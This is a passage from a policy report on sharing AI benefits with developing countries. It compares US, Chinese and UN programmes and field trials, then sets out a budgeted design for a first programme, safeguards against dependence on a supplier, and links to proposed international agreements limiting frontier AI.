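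American exports come with stricter security terms than China has announced for its training places, since packages must comply with export controls and rules about who may use the technology. These terms are meant to keep chips and models from reaching rivals. They don't require the buyer to test AI systems for dangerous abilities, and they don't limit what American developers build.

### The United Nations' network and proposed fund

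The UN could offer poorer countries help that neither frontier AI state controls, but it has little money for this. In the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, member states asked Secretary-General Guterres for ways to finance AI capacity building, which means giving countries the skills, data and computing they need to use AI and develop their own. Guterres proposed a voluntary Global Fund for AI and, at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, gave it a target of $3 billion.

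Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026) reported in July that detailed recommendations for the fund were still to come. By then, more than 20 countries, including China, had nominated centres for a UN-supported network on AI capacity building. These nominations identify possible training sites but don't fund teachers or reserve computing time.

A $3 billion fund divided equally among 130 developing countries would give each about $23 million. That could pay for several years of training, local-language data and modest cloud use, or for a small part of one large data centre. The fund would do more good if it concentrated on countries and projects that other donors neglect. Contributions are also voluntary, the same problem that left the Cali Fund nearly empty.

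Guterres wants developing countries to be able to build AI systems with their own data, languages and expertise, and he wants governments to adopt common approaches to testing and risk management. In the July account, these are parallel priorities, and access to the network does not depend on meeting a safety standard. Sharing without a safety condition suits teacher training and public-service tools, but not large amounts of compute.

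### Promises at the New Delhi summit

Guterres gave the target at the AI Impact Summit in India, the fourth in a series that began with a meeting on AI safety in Britain in 2023. By the India summit, the main subject had shifted towards access and development. More than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration at the end.

The declaration supports a charter on spreading access to basic AI resources, a shared collection of AI uses that other countries could copy, and a collection of tools and tests for making systems trustworthy. All three are voluntary, and the declaration does not guarantee any country computing time or money. The collections could save a health ministry from repeating another country's mistakes if somebody keeps them up to date and explains what failed as well as what worked.

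Leading American and Indian AI companies promised to publish more aggregated evidence on how people use AI and to improve testing in different languages and cultural settings. Better testing could matter a lot to recipients, because a model that gives safe medical advice in English may make dangerous mistakes in a language with little training data. Even if testing finds these mistakes, the company still has to fix the model.

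The largest figures at the summit were for investment. India's government said that infrastructure pledges had passed $250 billion, and Microsoft said it was on course to spend $50 billion by 2030 on bringing AI to the Global South. Some of this money will build things that schools and clinics use. But a company that builds a data centre expects customers to pay for it, so these figures should not be counted as aid.

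### Three projects with measured results

The best evidence of benefits comes from much smaller projects. Penda Health, a chain of low-cost clinics in Nairobi, built a tool on OpenAI's hosted GPT-4o model that checks a clinician's notes during a visit and warns of possible mistakes. Penda and OpenAI tested it across 15 clinics and 39,849 patient visits, giving the tool to only some of the clinicians. Doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. That is about one diagnostic error avoided for every 18 visits.

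It is less clear whether patients recovered better. At follow-up, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. OpenAI also had a commercial interest in the result. Still, the study measured what clinicians did with real patients, which is much more informative than the number of accounts opened. Penda's staff needed coaching from managers before they used the warnings well, so a donor who paid only for the software would probably get less from it.

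In January 2026 the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced a $50 million programme to bring AI tools to 1,000 African primary-care clinics by 2028, starting in Rwanda. That averages $50,000 per clinic. Penda's results in Nairobi are a reason to try this, but Penda already had computers, electronic records and managers who could train staff. A rural clinic may need to spend much of its share on those first.

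The World Bank tested AI tutoring in Edo State, Nigeria, in 2024. Secondary-school students used Microsoft's Copilot chatbot in teacher-guided after-school English sessions for six weeks. Their English scores rose by 0.23 standard deviations relative to students who were not in the programme, enough to move a student from the middle of the group to about the 59th percentile. This is a large gain for six weeks, but the comparison students had no extra sessions, so the result combines the effect of the chatbot with the effect of more study time and a teacher's attention. A trial that gave the comparison group ordinary tutoring would show whether the AI was worth paying for.

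In 2025 India's agriculture ministry sent about 38 million farmers text messages predicting when the monsoon rains would arrive. The forecasts used AI models, including Google's open-weight NeuralGCM, and correctly warned of a long pause in the monsoon's advance. In follow-up phone surveys in two states, between 31% and 52% of farmers said they had changed their plans, such as when to prepare land or sow. The surveys did not measure harvests or incomes, and farmers who answer a government call may overstate how far they followed its advice.

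All three projects used AI for a narrow purpose, through an institution that already served the people concerned. None needed an agreement between frontier AI states. Their success also depended on the setting, since the same chatbot without a teacher, or the same forecast sent after sowing, might have brought no benefit.

### The programmes side by side

The table separates what each programme offers from what it had achieved by the latest reports in 2026.

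| Programme | Offer and intended users | Who pays, or on what terms | Record so far | Link to safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO | Work on access, standards and open-source software, for member states | States join by treaty | 38 signatories; China and Russia have approved the treaty | A general aim, with no limits on developers |
| China's pledges | 5,000 training places, regional centres and weather warnings, for developing countries | China provides the places over five years | Announced in July 2026 | No condition announced |
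| American AI Exports Program | Chips, cloud services, models and applications, for foreign buyers | Buyers pay, sometimes with US government finance | Guidance issued in March 2026 | Export controls and security rules |
| Pax Silica | Supply-chain projects and help buying American AI, for signatories | Members contribute industry, minerals or money | Eleven signatories; funding commitments from at least three | Secures supply chains, not models |
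| UN network and fund | Training and finance, for developing countries | Voluntary contributions | More than 20 countries nominated centres; fund still a proposal in July 2026 | Encourages common testing |
| New Delhi summit | Shared tools, examples and language tests, for any country | Voluntary | A declaration and company promises | Voluntary |
| Penda Health and OpenAI | Warnings of clinical errors, for clinics in Nairobi | Company-hosted model | Fewer errors; no clear change in recovery | Clinicians make the decisions |
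| World Bank tutoring | English practice, for students in Edo State | Public programme using Microsoft's chatbot | Higher scores after six weeks | Teachers supervise |
| Indian monsoon forecasts | Planting advice, for 38 million farmers | Free messages; published model | Many surveyed farmers changed plans | Narrow use, little need for one |

None of these programmes requires recipients to accept limits on advanced AI in return for benefits, and none has made its sponsor accept such limits. They therefore test only early sharing, and can't show whether recipients would later agree to conditions to keep what they have.

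### Little sign of trust between rivals

The United States and China have sometimes supported the same statements on sharing AI benefits. In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted one AI resolution led by the United States and another, on capacity building, led by China, and each country co-sponsored the other's. Both countries later endorsed the New Delhi declaration. This suggests that access for poorer countries is one of the easier subjects for them to agree on.

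Countries have made less progress on agreeing rules than on sharing. At the New Delhi summit, Kratsios said that the United States would "totally reject global governance of AI". The United States is not a founding member of WAICO, and China is not in Pax Silica. The large programmes give the two rivals almost no practice cooperating, because each helps third countries. A Chinese training course for Tanzanian officials may build trust between China and Tanzania, but it gives an American negotiator no new information about whether China would keep a promise to limit training runs.

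Trust between giver and recipient would be easier to observe. A programme's evaluators could, for example, compare the number of places promised with the number filled, or check whether cloud credits arrived on time and whether the provider kept its terms after a political dispute. China's training pledge runs until 2031, so it will be several years before its delivery can be judged fairly. The export programme will be harder to assess, since a satisfied customer may trust the product without trusting the government behind it.

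### Are recipients choosing sides?

American critics see China's efforts as a bid for influence. *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) describes Chinese diplomats as waging an AI governance "offensive". China's leaders present the same activity as a response to developing countries' needs. Both descriptions can be accurate, because a useful training course can also earn goodwill. The United States is at least as open about the strategic purpose of its export order.

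None of the roughly two dozen WAICO members named in official and press accounts is among the eleven signatories of Pax Silica. This seems to support the critics, but the two main groupings were never likely to overlap much. Pax Silica chooses countries for their place in the AI supply chain, while WAICO appeals mainly to developing countries, most of which have no chip industry or large investment fund.

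Individual countries look much less divided. In November 2025, eight months before Tokayev praised WAICO in Shanghai, Kazakhstan agreed a deal worth up to $2 billion for Nvidia chips. Vietnam joined WAICO while maintaining close economic ties with the United States. China has promised cooperation centres to groups that include Pax Silica members. Singapore is in ASEAN, Qatar and the Emirates are in the Arab League, and India and the Emirates are in BRICS, a group of large emerging economies. Taking help from both sides is probably sensible for these governments.

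That choice may become harder to maintain as systems grow. A ministry can easily send staff to one course in Shanghai and another in California. But once it has put its patient records on one company's cloud, trained thousands of nurses on that company's tools and written its purchasing rules to match, switching would be expensive. The governments that signed up to WAICO or Pax Silica have not necessarily reached that point, and membership lists don't show which ones have. Better evidence would be the share of a country's public computing that comes from one supplier, the cost of switching, and whether the supplier's government has ever used that dependence to make demands.

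Competition between sponsors can help recipients in the meantime. A country with a Chinese offer can ask an American company for a lower price, local data storage or work for its own firms, and vice versa. But sponsors may choose projects for their publicity value, leaving a capital city with two showcase AI centres while rural clinics still have no connection. A recipient can reduce that risk by deciding what it needs before offers arrive and refusing any that would stop it from working with other sponsors.

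## Designing the first programme

A planner who has found a low-risk benefit and a good reason to share it early still has to decide which problem to tackle, where, through whom and on what terms. Suppose a group of donors has $100 million to spend over three years. That is enough to do real good in a few countries, but dividing it equally among 130 developing countries would give each about $770,000, which would achieve very little.

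### Start with a problem

Donors can start from a product they already have or from a problem the recipient wants to solve. Starting from a product is quicker, since a company may already have spare cloud credits and an available team. But AI tools often work badly outside the setting they were built for. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) describes a medical AI in Nigeria, trained on data from wealthy countries, that recommended more laboratory tests than local conditions warranted. By contrast, the designers of Rori, a maths tutor in Ghana, built it for basic phones and weak connections. Students gained nearly a year of learning for as little as $5 each.

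The same report advises governments to use predictive AI in back offices before they offer generative AI to the public. A system that forecasts which clinics will run out of malaria drugs has no contact with patients, and staff can check its forecasts against what happened. The Nairobi trial of an AI tool for clinicians shows that front-line systems can help too, but Penda had managers to coach its staff. A ministry without such managers would do better to start with back-office systems.

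The donors should also ask what the ministry would buy with the same amount in cash. If it would hire nurses, the AI tool has to do more good than the nurses would. Dennis and colleagues note that recipients may value cash more than goods or services of equal cost. In-kind help makes sense when the donor can supply it much more cheaply than the recipient could buy it, or when nobody sells what the recipient needs, such as speech data in a minority language.

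### What recipients need first

A school without electricity cannot use a free AI service. In 2024, 655 million people, or one in 12, had no electricity, according to the UN's *Energy Compacts* (2026). More than 560 million of them lived in sub-Saharan Africa. Xinhua's *655 mln people worldwide still live without electricity* (2026) reports that electrification there must triple its pace to reach everyone by 2030. *A record number of people in Africa gained electricity access in 2025* (Cozzi, Wetzel and colleagues, 2026) reports that the situation has improved somewhat since 2024.

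Two billion people are still offline in 2026. The ITU, the UN agency for digital technologies, estimates that 93% of people in high-income countries use the internet, compared with 32% in low-income countries (ITU, 2026). Building more towers would close only part of this gap, because 97% of people worldwide already live within reach of at least a 3G signal, but only 76% go online. Many of those who have a signal but stay offline lack a device, the money or the skills. In low-income countries, only 57% of people aged ten or over own a mobile phone. In the least developed countries, a basic mobile data plan costs 6.1% of average income, about three times the international affordability target.

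Data and skills are harder to count. A ministry needs local data to test a model on its country's languages and patients, and it needs staff who can tell when the results are poor. More than half of the government agencies in a World Bank survey had no way to evaluate how well their AI systems worked. Low-income countries have roughly 8% of the world's people, but the World Bank's *Small AI, Big Impact* (2026) reports that they account for less than 1% of ChatGPT use. These gaps in data and skills help explain their low share.

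Small gaps add up quickly. Suppose a programme offers an AI tutor to a million students. Of their schools, 70% have reliable power, 60% of those have a good enough connection, 80% of those teach in a language the tutor handles well, and half of those have a trained teacher. The number of students who benefit is

1,000,000 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 168,000.

Training the remaining teachers would double the number of students helped to 336,000, while buying more model access would help no additional students. Before agreeing a budget, the donors should therefore visit a sample of sites to find out which shortage keeps the most people from benefiting.

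Sometimes the programme can work around what recipients lack instead of supplying it. Text messages reach basic phones, and small models can run offline on cheap hardware. But people without phones still can't receive texts, and a nurse using a model still has to recognise bad advice.

### Which countries to include

The moral case for sharing favours the poorest countries. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh find that the argument from human rights is strongest where people have serious unmet needs, weakens as those needs are met, and eventually no longer applies. A donor who wants quick results would instead choose a middle-income country with good networks and a capable digital ministry, which can start within months. Donors may also prefer allies, which makes the programme easier to fund at home but harder to present as fair.

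A reasonable compromise is to choose places where the need is severe and the programme can fix what is missing within three years. A district with power and phone coverage but no trained staff would qualify, but not one that needs a new electricity grid, which a development bank should probably deal with first. Some of the money should go to preparing places for a second round, because taking only districts that are ready now would keep excluding the people with the least.

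Five countries seems about right for a $100 million programme. The Gates Foundation and OpenAI programme for African clinics averages $50,000 a clinic. At that rate the donors could equip 2,000 clinics, or 400 per country, which is enough to justify a permanent support team in each country.

### Who should deliver it

| Channel | What it does well | What can go wrong | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
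| One government to another | Decides quickly, with one budget | A change of government or a quarrel can end it | Cables, power and training |
| Multilateral body, such as a development bank | Applies common rules and can buy from several suppliers | It starts slowly and depends on contributions | Work in several countries |
| Company | Knows its product and can start within weeks | It is also looking for customers, and may change its terms | Trials and discounted access |
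| Regional body | Combines members' demand and shares fixed costs | Members may argue over who hosts the facilities | Language data, joint purchasing and technical support |

Regional cooperation deserves more attention than it usually gets. Wiaterek and Snoeij want developing countries to identify where they have bargaining power, and suggest that India could use its huge market to demand better terms from AI companies. Small countries may gain similar bargaining power by buying together. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* also recommends regional cooperation on infrastructure in sub-Saharan Africa, which has 18% of the world's people and 0.6% of its data-centre capacity.

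Founding a new organisation would take up too much of a three-year programme. An existing development bank could hold the money, a regional team could choose and test the tools, and companies could compete to supply them. This would need more coordination than a gift from one company, but no single supplier would control the programme.

### COVAX and promises that did not bind

A multilateral buyer depends on its suppliers to deliver. In 2020 the vaccine alliance Gavi, WHO and their partners set up COVAX to buy Covid-19 vaccines and share them among countries. It aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021, enough for about a fifth of the population of participating countries. It did not reach one billion until mid-January 2022, and had delivered nearly two billion when it closed at the end of 2023.

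COVAX was late partly because rich countries signed contracts with manufacturers while it was still raising money. It then relied heavily on one supplier, the Serum Institute of India. When infections surged in India in March 2021, the government restricted exports to keep vaccine for its own people. UNICEF, which handled much of the shipping, expected COVAX to be 190 million doses behind by the end of June. The Serum Institute's deliveries to COVAX did not resume until November.

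COVAX's contract with the manufacturer did not bind the Indian government. Rich countries' pledges to donate spare doses were weaker still, since each government could decide when to send them. Many doses arrived at short notice and close to their expiry dates. In December 2021 alone, poorer countries turned down more than 100 million, mostly because they could not use them in time. As supply improved, shortages of staff and cold storage became a bigger obstacle.

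A programme that buys AI services faces similar risks. A provider short of computing capacity may serve its best-paying customers first, and its government may restrict exports. The donors should pay early for guaranteed capacity, with a penalty if the provider fails to supply it, and should sign up suppliers in more than one country. They should also ask each supplier's government to state in writing when it would block the service. The statement may not be enforceable, but if a government refuses to give one, the donors will learn of the risk before anyone depends on the supplier. Finally, cloud credits that expire in six months will go to waste if the clinics need a year to get ready, as vaccines do when they arrive too close to their expiry date.

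### Dividing the money

Equal shares for each country and equal shares for each person lead to very different results. Dennis and colleagues list the choice between them among the unanswered questions about benefit sharing. Suppose a programme has $24 million for three countries with populations of 2 million, 20 million and 200 million. Each country would get $8 million if the money were divided equally by country, but they would get about $0.2 million, $2.2 million and $21.6 million respectively if it were divided equally by person.

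| Rule | Small country | Medium country | Large country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal share for each country | $8.0m ($4.00 a person) | $8.0m ($0.40) | $8.0m ($0.04) |
| Equal share for each person | $0.2m ($0.11) | $2.2m ($0.11) | $21.6m ($0.11) |
| $2 million each, then the rest by population | $2.2m ($1.08) | $3.6m ($0.18) | $18.2m ($0.09) |

A country that received $200,000 under an equal per-person split could barely pay for a small team, although that split sounds fairest. The third rule covers each country's fixed costs, such as testing and a support office, and then divides the remaining money by population. The donors could adjust the population-based share for poverty.

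COVAX at first allocated doses in proportion to population until each country had enough for a fifth of its people. That rule was easy to explain and hard for donors to manipulate, but it ignored where the virus was spreading fastest and which countries could use the doses. An AI programme can avoid sending countries money they can't yet use by releasing it in stages as sites become ready, and reserving a country's share for a fixed period if it needs longer.

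### Conditions and the example of GPS

Conditions on how people use a benefit are easier to defend than conditions on what a government does elsewhere. A provider can reasonably ask a health ministry to secure its accounts and not resell access. If it also asks for the country's vote at the United Nations, it is using patients as leverage. Safety conditions can also burden recipients, who, as Dennis and colleagues point out, might have to accept equipment that lets outsiders monitor shared compute and so limits their freedom to use it.

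A programme can keep conditions light by giving everybody a basic service and restricting only the most sensitive version. The United States did this with the Global Positioning System (GPS), whose satellites broadcast a signal that anyone can use and an encrypted one for the military. In 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed off course, President Reagan promised civil aircraft free use of the system.

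The American military worried that enemies would use the civilian GPS signal to guide weapons, so it added errors that limited civilian receivers to an accuracy of about 100 metres. The signal was still very useful to ships and aircraft, and the government did not have to vet each user.

The restriction lost its value as people found ways around it. A ground station that knows its own position can measure the error and broadcast a correction, and by the 1990s the US Coast Guard was doing this for shipping. During the Gulf War the military switched off the added errors because many of its troops were using civilian receivers. In 1996 President Clinton promised to end the degradation within a decade, with yearly reviews from 2000. By May 2000 the government had shown that it could instead deny the signal in a particular region. It ended the degradation that month, and civilian accuracy improved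 roughly tenfold overnight.

An AI programme could similarly give every clinic a basic model and reserve stronger ones for users who accept closer monitoring. It could review these limits whenever it reviews its risk ratings. But GPS is a one-way broadcast, so serving another user costs nothing extra. An AI provider pays for each request and can see what people ask, so it has more reason to limit use and more ability to interfere.

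GPS also shows that a promise of continued access may not be enough to reassure other countries. In 1994 the United States told the International Civil Aviation Organization that it would give at least six years' notice before ending the civilian service. Europe and China still built their own systems, partly because they did not want to depend on one that the American military controlled.

### Dependence and coercion

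The most serious objection to hosted AI services is that a recipient may come to rely on something a foreign company or government can cut off. Dennis and colleagues describe how this could happen even to a country that freely accepted a good offer. Its hospitals and tax offices build their work around a foreign model, old skills and systems disappear, and the supplier's government then threatens to withdraw access unless the country adopts some policy. The threat can work without being carried out. In 1977, for instance, Taiwanese officials favoured giving way over their nuclear programme because the United States controlled their reactor fuel.

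A supplier can also cut off a customer for reasons unrelated to the customer's government. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union imposed sanctions on it, although India had imposed none. Microsoft restored the services within days, after Nayara went to court in Delhi, a step that a rural clinic could not take.

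How much a supplier can demand depends on what a cut-off would cost. Suppose a ministry needs nine months to replace a service, loses the equivalent of $1 million for each month without it, and spends $2 million on the change. It would be better off accepting any demand that costs it less than $11 million. Protections reduce that figure:

| Protection | Months without service | Cost of the gap | Cost of switching | Total |
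|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | $9m | $2m | $11m |
| Six months' notice | 3 | $3m | $2m | $5m |
| A second supplier and portable data | 2 | $2m | $0.5m | $2.5m |
| All of these | 0 | $0 | $0.5m | $0.5m |

The numbers are invented, but they show why several modest protections can do more than one strong promise. Each can also fail.

Notice periods give a ministry time to move to another service, if the supplier honours them. Sanctions or export controls can override a supplier's contract overnight, as Nayara found, so the donors should keep enough money in reserve to pay for an emergency replacement.

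The World Bank's preferred way to reduce dependence is to use **several suppliers**. It recommends buying models and cloud services from many countries and making sure a government can replace one without rebuilding the whole system. It cites India's UPI and Brazil's Pix, instant-payment networks that many banks and apps can join. But using two American companies offers little protection against an American export rule, and two applications may run on the same cloud without the ministry knowing. A second supplier also doubles the ministry's testing. Giving that supplier a small share of real work, perhaps a tenth, would show that it is ready.

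**Portable data** means that the ministry can take its records elsewhere in a format other systems can read. It should also own its instructions to the model, the corrections its staff have made, and the test questions it uses to judge quality. A fine-tuned model on the provider's servers is harder to move, but if the ministry has the training examples, it can usually adapt another model.

**Local operation** offers the strongest protection because nobody abroad can switch off a model on the ministry's own computer. It has also become more practical. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* found that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less. The ministry still needs power, spare parts and someone who can install security fixes. The provider can no longer stop misuse, so this option suits narrow tools and models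 that are already public.

**A recipient vote** can stop donors from quietly changing the rules. When members of the ozone fund's committee could not agree, decisions needed separate majorities of donors and recipients. An AI programme could require the same before anyone cut a country's funding or added a condition. This would make it harder for a donor to present a political decision as an administrative one, though it couldn't force a company to keep serving a customer.

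### When safety and reliability conflict

A service is safer to share if the provider can withdraw it, but that power also makes it riskier for recipients to depend on the service. If someone in a health ministry is using a hosted model to design malware, the provider needs to act within minutes. Clinics that use the same model may need a year's warning before they lose it, and no notice period can satisfy both needs.

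The contract can narrow the conflict by setting separate rules for different reasons for withdrawal. If the provider suspected a safety problem, it could act at once, but only against the account or function involved. It would have to give its evidence to an independent reviewer within, say, three days, and supply the other users with a more limited model in the meantime. To withdraw for any other reason, such as a budget cut or a diplomatic dispute, it would have to give 12 months' notice.

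It is still unclear who decides what counts as a safety problem. A provider may be unable to reveal its evidence without helping attackers, and a government could invent a security concern to justify pressure. The reviewer can expose a weak excuse, but the service may already have stopped by then.

The type of access should match the importance of the service. A tool that clinics need every day should be safe enough that nobody will want to withdraw it, and it should run locally or have a tested replacement. A powerful general model that the provider must be able to cut off should be used for work that can wait, such as research or drafting. The first programme should exclude services that are both essential and dangerous.

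### A three-year, $100 million budget

Suppose the donors choose five countries and first draw up the budget in the second column below. It includes $10 million a year for model access.

| Item | First plan | Revised plan |
|---|---|---|
| Power, connections and devices | $28m | $28m |
| Training and local support staff | $22m | $37m |
| Local-language data and adaptation | $9m | $9m |
| Model access | $30m | $15m |
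| Testing, security and evaluation | $6m | $6m |
| Reserve for a cut-off or change of supplier | $5m | $5m |
| **Total** | **$100m** | **$100m** |

The $30 million is far too much if AI prices keep falling. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) measured the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in maths, science and games of skill. Since 2023, that cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. At that rate, the price of a new car would fall from $50,000 to $296 in two years (Roodman and Bye, 2026, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*).

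If the programme's costs fell at the same rate, the service that costs $10 million in the first year would cost

$10 million ÷ 13 ≈ $0.77 million in the second year, and

$0.77 million ÷ 13 ≈ $0.06 million in the third.

The three years would cost about $10.8 million, leaving $19.2 million of the original $30 million unspent. A donor locked into the first year's price would pay about 170 times the going price in the third year.

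Other estimates of the fall vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites work that found a yearly drop of 3.23-fold on one maths test and 24.5-fold on another, and a study with estimates ranging from 10-fold to 1,000-fold.

| Assumption | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price falls 3.23-fold a year | $10m | $3.10m | $0.96m | $14.1m |
| Price falls 13-fold a year | $10m | $0.77m | $0.06m | $10.8m |
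| Price falls 24.5-fold a year | $10m | $0.41m | $0.02m | $10.4m |
| Price falls 13-fold, but use grows tenfold each year | $10m | $7.69m | $5.92m | $23.6m |

Even the slowest fall in prices would leave more than half of the $30 million unspent, so the revised plan allows $15 million. Growing use is a bigger risk to the budget than slower price falls. Clinics may find new uses for the tool, or move from short answers to agents that do long tasks. The donors should approve such growth when it helps patients, not just because money is available.

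There are three reasons to be careful with the 13-fold figure. TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling* (2026) explains that it tracks the cost of a fixed level of performance, not the average price that customers pay. Performance on a science exam may also be a poor guide to performance on medical notes in Hausa. Finally, much of the saving comes from changing models. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) repeats an example in which OpenAI's o3 answered difficult science questions for about $0.30 each in January 2025, and under 18 months later a different model, GPT-5.6 Luna, did about as well for $0.0004 each. A ministry that stayed with o3 would have missed most of that fall. Each change of model needs new safety tests and perhaps some retraining of staff, so the testing budget should not shrink along with the price.

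Because AI prices are falling fast, the programme should buy model access for six to 12 months at a time, with the right to change models and to renegotiate if the market price drops. Martindale (2026), in *The price of AI is crashing*, notes that vendor loyalty and subscriptions have limited appeal when prices fall this fast. Even a 50% discount for a three-year commitment is a bad deal if the price is about to fall by more than 90%.

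Even with short supplier contracts, the donors can promise each ministry three years of a defined service, such as a tool that passes the ministry's own tests and handles 50,000 clinic visits a day. They should not promise a particular model or a fixed sum for access. The programme then takes the risk of finding a supplier each year, which it can afford because the price will probably be lower each time.

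Staff and maintenance need longer funding commitments. By the third year, a ministry might be able to pay the $60,000 for model access itself, but it would struggle to take over several million dollars in support costs. Grigorian (2026), in *Developing Countries Can't Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race*, notes that many of these governments have high debts and little room in their budgets. If support costs $8 million in the third year, the $15 million moved from model access would cover almost two more years. Donors should let the programme spend that money after the third year, or it will probably buy extra subscriptions before the deadline.

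### Measuring success

Accounts opened and people trained are easy to count, but they show only what the programme supplied. Evaluators should also measure whether people use the tool, whether their work improves, and whether patients or students are better off. The Nairobi trial found fewer clinical errors but no clear change in recovery, so evaluators who measured only errors might overstate the benefit to patients.

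The 2,000 clinics can't all start on the same day, so the evaluators could choose 1,000 by lottery to start in the first year and have the rest start in the second. During the first year, the waiting clinics would provide a fair comparison with those using the tool. Some of the waiting clinics could get ordinary training or extra staff time at a cost similar to the tool's, which would make this a stronger test than the tutoring trial in Nigeria.

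Before launch, the donors should also agree on measures of reliability, such as days without service and the time a clinic needs to switch to its second supplier. They should agree, too, to assess whether the service is still running and useful a year after they stop paying.

### Warning signs

Managers may not report problems if they fear losing their funding. Donors and recipients should agree in advance on the warning signs and how to respond to them, so that a manager who reports a problem gets help. The thresholds below are starting points.

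| Warning sign | Response |
|---|---|
| Fewer than half of the clinics use the tool after three months | Stop opening new sites, find out what is missing, and move money to it |
| One account makes far more requests than its clinic could need | Cap that account and check for sharing or resale, while the others continue |
| Error rates are worse in a local language or for one group of patients | Stop using the tool for those cases, go back to the previous procedure, and fund better data and tests |
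| The programme pays more than twice the market price for the same quality | Renegotiate, or switch at the next renewal |
| One supplier handles more than 80% of the work | Give the second supplier more of it and hold a practice switch |
| A practice switch fails | Add no essential services until one succeeds |
| Trained staff keep leaving | Train more than one person at each site, and spend more on local posts |
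| A donor or supplier's government makes an unrelated political demand | Inform the recipients, put any change to a vote, and prepare to use the reserve |
| A ministry has no budget for the service six months before support ends | Reduce it to what the ministry can afford, and use the money saved on model access to extend support |

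## Connecting the first programme to a comprehensive agreement

A first programme can help thousands of clinics and still make a comprehensive agreement less likely. Governments may present it as proof that they already cooperate on AI and let the talks lapse. Or donors may add one benefit after another until an undecided state already has everything it would have joined the agreement to get. Donors can reduce both risks by writing a few rules into the programme before it starts, although no rule will make frontier AI states accept limits they don't want.

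### Rules that link sharing to an agreement

Donors can start by publishing a list of the benefits they are holding back for the comprehensive agreement, so that every government knows what it would gain by joining. The list should promise a continuing service rather than a particular product. Access to each new model on its release date stays valuable as long as the provider stays ahead, whereas access to one named model loses most of its value when an open model catches up, perhaps within months. The same applies to advanced chips. Belfield (2024) points out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that they are hard to stockpile because each generation soon falls behind the next.

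Benefits can also come in stages, with published conditions for entering each one. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, finds that the conditions for relaxing limits on AI that best track the danger are often the hardest to check. Entry conditions have the same problem. A rule that a country must govern AI responsibly is close to what donors care about, but no country can prove it has met it. For a first programme, it is better to require a country to pass two security audits. Audits may miss the real danger, but they are easy to check, and a country can pass them without depending on the donors' goodwill.

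Conditions that involve compute need frequent review. Scher and colleagues cite research finding that better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given capability by a factor of about three each year. If that continued, a training run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations two years from now would achieve what takes 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> today, which is more than the estimated compute behind Kimi K2.5. Their draft agreement provides for a review conference every three years, which they accept may be too slow. An early programme could copy another of its provisions, which lets the head of the agreement's technical body change a threshold immediately, for up to 30 days, if waiting would be a security risk.

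An expiry date forces governments to decide whether an interim arrangement still makes sense. Finke recommends that a first agreement to limit AI last five years, with a possible two-year extension if the parties still cannot agree on when to relax the limits. But developers could prepare to expand as soon as the limits end, and lobbyists would know when to apply pressure. In a sharing programme, a donor could demand new concessions as the date approaches from a ministry that can't go without the service. Only benefits that people can manage without for a while, such as extra research compute, should therefore expire automatically.

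Money in escrow, which a third party holds until agreed conditions are met, can protect a recipient from a donor that changes its mind. Suppose donors promise a ministry $10 million a year for ten years, and deposit $20 million with a development bank to cover the last two years. If they stop paying after the fourth year without showing that the ministry broke the rules, the bank releases the deposit to the ministry. The donors still save $40 million by breaking their promise, so the deposit gives them little reason to keep it, but it gives the ministry two years to find other funding.

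Donors also need a rule for withdrawing benefits after a breach. They are much more likely to withdraw one stage of benefits than to carry out a threat of total exclusion, which would close clinics.

### How five proposals use benefits

Researchers have proposed several agreements that a programme like this could lead to, but no group of states has adopted any of them. The proposals differ most in what members would receive and how soon.

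*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes that the United States and its allies lead a group whose members commit to regulating frontier AI at home, sharing its benefits, and stopping non-members from undercutting the rules. Members could choose from subsidised access to models, help with adapting them, reserved computing capacity, training, and cash. An international body would inspect members, and members would also review one another. A state that broke the rules could lose access to frontier hardware and software. O'Keefe warns that a recipient might leave and keep its chips or model weights, so sharing has to give recipients real capabilities without helping them to defect.

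Belfield proposes building an international AI agency in five phases. National AI safety institutes would first test frontier models, then set up ways to share information and agree on common standards at AI summits. The agency would begin to monitor compliance only after that, and would finally try out audits and inspections of data centres. It would also promote access to AI, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear technology. A separate agreement would let countries import large numbers of advanced chips only if they met the agency's standards. This agreement would affect fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips. Belfield expects China would probably be outside the agency at first, which would make the agency a weak basis for limits on the two main frontier AI states.

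In 2023 Robert Trager and colleagues proposed certifying whole countries. As Scholefield and colleagues explain, an international organisation would check whether a country's AI rules met a common standard, and certified countries would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. Governments would have a strong reason to join, but mostly because they could lose trade they already have. A poor country that buys all its AI from abroad could see certification more as a penalty for having a small regulator than as a share in the benefits.

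Scholefield and colleagues recommend a conditional treaty, under which developers could train models above a compute threshold only if they passed audits of the model, their security and their management. If a safety institute found an unacceptable risk, the government responsible would have to pause the work. Scholefield and colleagues think the most promising incentives for joining are benefit sharing and trade, but they do not specify what members would receive or when, so negotiators would have to add those terms.

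Scher and colleagues propose the strictest limits. The United States and China would lead a halt to training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, and inspectors would monitor runs above 10<sup>22</sup>. Existing AI services could continue. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s (about $500,000 for all 16 in 2025) would have to be kept in a monitored facility. Only members could own AI infrastructure that would be dangerous without supervision, so access to it is one of the main benefits of joining.

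| Proposal | What members get | When | In return for | Main checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
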